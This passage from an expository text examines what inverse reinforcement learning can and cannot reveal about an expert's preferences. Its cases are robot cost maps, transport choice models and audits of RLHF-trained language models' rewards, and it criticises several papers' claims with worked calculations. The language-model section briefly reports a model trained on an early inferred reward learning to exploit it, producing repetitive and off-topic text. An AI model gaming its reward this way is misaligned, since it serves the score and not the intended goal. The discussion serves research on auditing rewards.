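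This result is a good reason not to judge a cost map by eye. The score was the loss on held-out routes, which measures behaviour, so it does not show that MMP had found the teacher's own costs. In another experiment, MMP learned one cost map from a single route along a road and another from a single route that kept to the trees. In a new region, the planner followed roads with the first map and went into the trees with the second. The maps captured a real difference between the demonstrations, but nobody checked how strong either preference was.

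The later outdoor trials used Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle built for extreme terrain. An operator drew example routes on overhead images, and LEARCH, MMP's nonlinear successor, learned a cost map for long-range planning. For a site of about 60 square kilometres, Ratliff and colleagues compared the learned map with one that an engineer had tuned by hand. They used fresh routes from a team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs. The average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the engineered one. Crusher drove more than 600 km with learned maps in official tests, and on two courses it tried both kinds:

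| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no overhead map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther but incurred 23 and 15 per cent less cost. These costs come from Crusher's onboard perception system, which engineers had developed over several years and which Ratliff and colleagues treat as an estimate of the true risk. By that estimate the driving improved, although there is only one set of figures per map and no measure of spread. The learned costs could not be compared with those of the person who drew the routes.

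LEARCH allowed for imprecision in the routes people draw, which improved the driving but made the learned costs harder to interpret. It required only that a lowest-cost route lie within a corridor around the drawn one. Corridors of moderate width reduced the loss on held-out routes, but a corridor also lets more cost functions fit the same drawing. It also makes the objective non-convex, so the answer can depend on where training starts. Ratliff and colleagues report that with more than a few examples, all the answers they reached were satisfactory. That is enough for driving a vehicle, but two cost maps that both produce good routes may still assign different costs to grass.

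### Commuters and car owners

Transport planners often need the weights themselves, because they want to know how people would respond to a toll or a closed road. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and daily activities. They warn that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences", and that a reward that reproduces today's traffic may not predict the effect of a toll.

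Economists have long estimated such preferences with random-utility models, which score each route by a weighted sum of attributes, such as travel time and price, plus a random term. Suppose each minute lowers a route's score by 0.2 and each euro lowers it by 0.5. The traveller would then pay up to 0.40 euros to save a minute, or 24 euros to save an hour. Multiplying both weights by three leaves these amounts unchanged, so we can read the value of time from the weights even if their scale is arbitrary.

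It is only as reliable as the model, though. Tran and colleagues list a correct set of available routes among the conditions, but analysts don't observe which routes a traveller considered. If the expert on Map 1 never noticed the way across the grass, choosing the road is no evidence about the cost of grass, and we can't conclude that grass costs at least twice as much as road. A flexible reward can still fit the observed trips by absorbing the effects of this kind of mistake, congestion or faulty position data.

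Tran and colleagues grade evidence by the claims it can support. Held-out trips test how well a model predicts behavior for the same population and network, and trips on another network test whether it transfers. To test whether a model has recovered preferences, a researcher needs an actual intervention or data generated from known preferences. By August 2026, they found that transport studies had the strongest evidence on planning for large networks, rewards that vary with context, incomplete trajectories and generating activity schedules, but limited evidence on interventions and transfer between networks.

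In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps. They report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Better routes don't show that the individual parameters can be interpreted, and with more than three parameters for every trip, nobody should expect to read a single one as a traveller's dislike of hills.

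Rawat and Rust also describe a study of Danish car ownership where the inferred preferences mattered more. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and co-workers estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated the car market under other taxes. In the model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

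The simulation applies the estimated preferences to taxes Denmark had not tried, so its predictions could not be checked against what people did. The predictions also depend on all the model's assumptions about how people choose, including what they expect to happen. A household may keep an old car because it dislikes the trouble of buying another or because it underestimates future repairs. Either reason would explain the decision, but a campaign about repair costs would change only the underestimate.

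### A test for claims about weights

When no true cost is available, the data support a claim about the weights only if the claim holds for every cost consistent with the data. If it holds for only some of those costs, then whether the learned weights satisfy it depends on how the learning algorithm chose among them.

Let $r$, $g$ and $w$ be the costs of a road, grass and water cell. Maps 1 and 2 give $g\ge2r$ and $w\ge6r$, which makes the condition $w\ge2.5r$ from Map 1 redundant when $r$ is positive. These inequalities don't determine whether grass or water costs more, since the weights $(r,g,w)=(1,3,10)$ and $(1,100,6.5)$ both satisfy them.

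On Map 3, the robot can cross either four road cells or one grass cell, and the expert takes the grass. That adds an upper limit, $g\le4r$. Grass now costs between two and four times as much as road, and water costs at least six times as much as road, so

$$\frac{w}{g}\;\ge\;\frac{6r}{4r}\;=\;1.5.$$

The expert never chose between grass and water on any of the three maps, yet we can now tell that water is worse.

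Map 3 also determines the signs of the costs. Together with Map 1, it requires $2r\le g\le4r$, which is impossible if $r$ is negative, because $4r$ would be less than $2r$. If we also rule out an expert who is indifferent between routes, $r$ must be positive, and so must the other two costs. A researcher who had only Maps 1 and 2 would have had to assume that the costs are positive.

| Claim | Maps 1 and 2 | Maps 1, 2 and 3 |
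|---|---|---|
| Road has a positive cost | not supported | supported |
| Grass costs more than road | only if road has a positive cost | supported |
| Water costs more than grass | not supported | supported |
| Grass costs three times as much as road | not supported | between two and four times |
| Water costs ten times as much as road | not supported | at least six times, with no upper limit |

A computer can do the same calculation when there are dozens of features. To test whether water has a higher cost than grass, we fix the road cost at 1 and use a linear program to find the smallest value of $w-g$ that the inequalities allow. In this example the minimum is 2, at the weights (1, 4, 6). A positive minimum means that water has a higher cost than grass for all weights that satisfy the inequalities.

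The test assumes a perfect expert, but we can relax this by letting the expert accept a route that costs up to $k$ times as much as the cheapest one. If all costs are positive, the bounds become $w\ge6r/k$ and $g\le4kr$, so water costs at least $1.5/k^2$ times as much as grass. Water therefore still ranks above grass if the expert's routes cost up to about 22 per cent more than the cheapest ones. We should have much less confidence in a claim that fails once we allow a 1 per cent mistake.

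A single learned vector can change a great deal when the expert's costs have not changed at all. With Maps 1 and 2 and a floor of 0.5, MMP returned (0.5, 2, 4). Under those weights, the two routes on Map 3 tie at 2. The road route there has four cells that the expert avoided, so MMP requires it to cost 4 more than the grass. The margins are then

$$g\ge1+2r,\qquad g\le4r-4,\qquad w\ge1+6r,$$

and they can hold together only if $r$ is at least 2.5. The smallest solution is (2.5, 6, 16). The water weight has quadrupled because of a map without any water.

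The increase in the weight on water comes mostly from the scale needed for a margin of 4, so a reader who compared the two vectors might wrongly conclude that the expert had become much more afraid of water. The ratio of water to road has fallen from 8 to 6.4, further from the true ratio of 10. If the designer counted the whole detour by road as one mistake instead of four, the margin would be 1 and the answer would be (1, 3, 7), in which the weights for road and grass match the true ones exactly, by luck.

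### Signs, zeros and features

Finding the sign of a weight requires comparing options that differ in the total amount of some feature. The routes on Maps 1 and 3 differ in length, so the choices between them showed that driving is a cost. If every available route had the same number of cells, the choices would not show whether the driver likes or dislikes driving.

A learned weight of zero often reflects the selection rule or the data rather than the expert's indifference to a feature. On Map 1, the rule that minimised absolute weights gave both grass and water a zero, although the weights (1, 3, 10) were also consistent with the expert's behaviour. A feature the expert never encountered can also get a zero, like sand, which is missing from Map 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even with a noisy expert, the reward remains undetermined wherever the expert's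 behaviour never leads.

Choices support a claim that an expert is indifferent to a feature only if they bound its weight both above and below. Suppose shade adds an unknown amount $s$ to a road cell's cost of 1. The expert prefers 20 shaded cells to 21 sunny ones, so $20(1+s)\le21$ and $s$ is at most 0.05. The expert also prefers 20 sunny cells to 21 shaded ones, so $s$ is at least about −0.048. Shade therefore changes the cost of a road cell by no more than 5 per cent, which is a stronger result than a zero weight from an algorithm that favours zeros.

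When features are correlated, the data often determine their combined weight but not their individual weights. If all the grass on the three maps is also bumpy, the test supports a cost of between two and four road cells for bumpy grass, but it doesn't show how much of that cost comes from the grass and how much from the bumps. Weights of 3 for grass and 0 for bumps fit as well as 0 and 3, or 10 and −7. An engineer deciding whether to smooth the ground or mow it needs a map with smooth grass to separate the two weights.

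Omitted features are a more serious problem, because the test can support a false claim without warning. Suppose the water on Map 2 lies at the bottom of a steep bank that nobody recorded. The expert's choice there then shows only that water and bank together cost at least as much as six road cells. For water alone, we have only the factor of 2.5 from Map 1. We can no longer rank grass and water, since costs of 3.5 for grass, 3 for water and 4 for the bank fit all three maps. The test therefore supports a claim only relative to a list of features, and a careful reader would repeat the test with plausible additions to the list.

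The claim also depends on the assumed model of the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if this model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the expert's.

### Interpreting rewards without named weights

A neural network may assign a reward to every image or sentence without having a weight for any feature a person would recognise. In 2020 Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell tried to interpret such rewards with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on accidental properties of the training environment, and that the saliency methods often responded to irrelevant changes in the reward. They suggested that interpreting rewards may need different tools from interpreting policies.

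Potential shaping is one source of irrelevant changes. In the earlier example of a potential of 100 on the third cell of route E, a saliency method would probably highlight the costs of 101 and −99, even though the 100 added to one cost and subtracted from the other cancels out. Under the test for reading weights, these costs support claims about the gap between two routes' totals, but not about a single cell.

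In 2022 Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave proposed a method that searches among equivalent rewards for one that is easier to understand, and displays it instead of the original. In their experiments, people often understood the simplified reward better than the original.

This removes distractions, but the result still depends on what counts as simple. The costs of the seven moves along E, including the last one into the goal, must add up to 6. If we ask for the smallest sum of squares, each move costs about 0.86. If we ask for as few nonzero costs as possible, one move costs 6 and the others cost nothing. A reader would see a uniform dislike of driving in the first version and a strong dislike of one cell in the second. Both versions are equivalent to the true reward for choosing a route on Map 1, but neither equals it. Either is safe to use for questions only about totals.

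### Rewards inferred from language models

Later studies use inverse reinforcement learning to audit language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward function scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An auditor who has only the trained model might try to infer the reward function from its answers. So far researchers have mostly tested this on models they trained themselves, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. These researchers know the true reward, unlike those who studied drivers and commuters.

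In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They paired answers from before and after training to reduce toxicity, and treated the later answers as the expert's. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of an answer. They fitted the weights to give the expert's answer a higher reward than the other, counting a wrong ranking twice as heavily as a right one with the same difference in reward.

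As written, that objective has no minimum. Once the weights rank the pairs well, doubling them doubles the apparent success, so the size of the learned reward must be set by a limit on the weights or by when training stops. Individual weights also have no obvious meaning, because if we mixed the internal numbers in a reversible way, different weights would give exactly the same reward.

The learned rewards classified toxic sentences with an accuracy of 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues then used them to train models afresh. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model produced toxic text 12.4 per cent of the time before this training, 6.7 per cent after training with the true reward and 6.2 per cent with the learned one. For the larger model the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The larger model provides a weak test, because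 even the true reward barely changed its output. Together, these results validate only how the learned rewards behave when used to classify text or train a model.

Joselowitz and colleagues also examined the ambiguity directly by saving the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. They found eight versions that classified well but gave very different scores. Some gave high rewards to harmless sentences, and others gave strongly negative rewards to toxic ones. They regard this variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose among several interpretations that reflect different human preferences.

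That interpretation is hard to accept because all eight versions came from one training run on one model, whose reward was a single classifier, so they can't represent eight sets of preferences. Rewarding harmless text and punishing toxic text may also be equivalent. The model gives one answer to each prompt, so adding a constant to every reward never changes which answer is best. For example, rewards of 10 for harmless text and 0 for toxic text express the same preference as rewards of 0 and −10.

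The same point applies to Joselowitz and colleagues' comparison of the two model sizes. The smaller model's reward gave toxic sentences an average of about 1 and the larger model's gave them about −19, but the negative sign is not meaningful. Dividing the gap between the averages for toxic and harmless sentences by the typical spread within each group removes both the constant and the scale. The result is about 1.9 for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger, so the larger model's reward separates the groups better. Joselowitz and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise of a fixed size. Scale affects that test, because the same noise does less damage to a reward whose values are all ten times as large.

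In two 2025 papers, several of the same researchers tried to reduce the ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra importance to pairs that the learned reward ranked wrongly or almost equally, and proves that stricter conditions on these pairs shrink the set of acceptable rewards. But as with MMP, any weights that rank the pairs correctly can be scaled up to meet a larger margin, so we know no more about the expert's preferences than before.

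They also claim that the distance from the true reward can't increase when the set shrinks. This doesn't follow, because the smaller set may have lost the members closest to the true reward. Their results for a 410-million-parameter model include an example. The F1 score in the table measures how well a reward classifies toxic text, with a maximum of 1. The distance ignores scale and added constants, and ranges from 0 to 2.

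| Method | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, difficult pairs found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, difficult pairs found from small gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that this kind of method has the smallest distance, but their reported numbers don't support that. They also retrained another model and reduced its toxicity to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent for the true one. An auditor who saw only the classification and retraining results would have had no sign that a learned reward could be moving away from the true reward.

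In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single answer. They process the data in five rounds, using the result of each round as the starting belief for the next. The distribution narrows, and they conclude from this that the ambiguity is falling. Their method is closer to testing across all the weights consistent with the data, but their approximation treats the uncertainties in the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity an auditor is looking for.

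If two features always change together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, say to within 0.1. Weights that each had a standard deviation of 10 before the data were seen still have one of about 7 afterwards, because one weight can rise while the other falls. The best approximation that treats the weights as independent gives each a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an auditor relying on it would wrongly believe that both weights were known precisely.

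Bou and colleagues report that five rounds gave a far narrower distribution than one round, with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether data arrive together or in parts, so if both runs used the same data, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty in an answer's reward and the answer's distance from the training data. The formula for the variance largely guarantees this. With independent weights, the variance of the reward is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\phi_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty in weight $i$ and $\phi_i$ is the answer's feature, measured from the training average, so the variance grows as the features move away from that average.

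Bou and colleagues also trained new models with the recovered rewards. This is a harder test than classification because a new model can produce answers unlike any in the data, where errors in the reward begin to matter. A model trained with the reward from the first round learned to exploit it, producing repetitive text, sudden endings and answers that drifted off topic. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Bou and colleagues call the result strong evidence of a faithful representation of the model's objective, but the test shows only that the rewards lead to similar behaviour, and a reward can do that without being close to the original. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters.

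### Whether the remaining ambiguity matters

Some researchers would reply that a reward is right in every way that matters if it produces the right behaviour everywhere. Amin and colleagues call any ambiguity between behaviourally equivalent rewards "merely representational and of no real consequence". They take other kinds of ambiguity seriously, warning that failing to identify the reward makes it hard to know how well or how safely an agent will perform in other tasks.

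Their argument is sound for their own problem, where each task adds a known reward to the person's hidden one. Doubling the hidden reward without changing the known part could change the best policy, so rewards that differ in scale are not equivalent. They prove that the only remaining ambiguity is an added constant, which is harmless in tasks that never end. The remark therefore doesn't cover the unknown scale in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where tasks add no known reward.

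The scale matters as soon as someone combines a learned cost with another cost. Suppose a town charges robots a penalty of 2 for using route E on Map 1. Without the penalty, the weights (1, 3, 10) and (0.1, 0.3, 1) lead to the same route on every map. With it, they disagree:

| Weights | E with the penalty | A | B | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 10) | 8 | 9 | 21 | E |
| (0.1, 0.3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | A |

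The robot stays on E only if the learned weights are at least two thirds of their true size. Demonstrations without a penalty can't establish that, however many maps they cover.

The language model studies combine rewards in this way too. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If an inferred reward is ten times too large, the penalty has a tenth of its intended effect, unless the software rescales the reward first. Two inferred rewards that imply the same preferences could then produce different models, and comparing the models' toxicity would partly measure the difference in reward scale.

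An added constant is harmless in that training, but it can change which answers are blocked if an operator blocks every answer with a reward below zero. To classify single texts, Bou and colleagues instead choose the threshold using a separate set of examples with known labels. These examples supply the constant that is missing from the inferred reward.

Whether an ambiguity is harmless thus depends on how the cost function is used. Amin and colleagues are right that a planner performs equally well with any cost function in an equivalence class, provided that the new tasks are of the kind for which they proved the equivalence.
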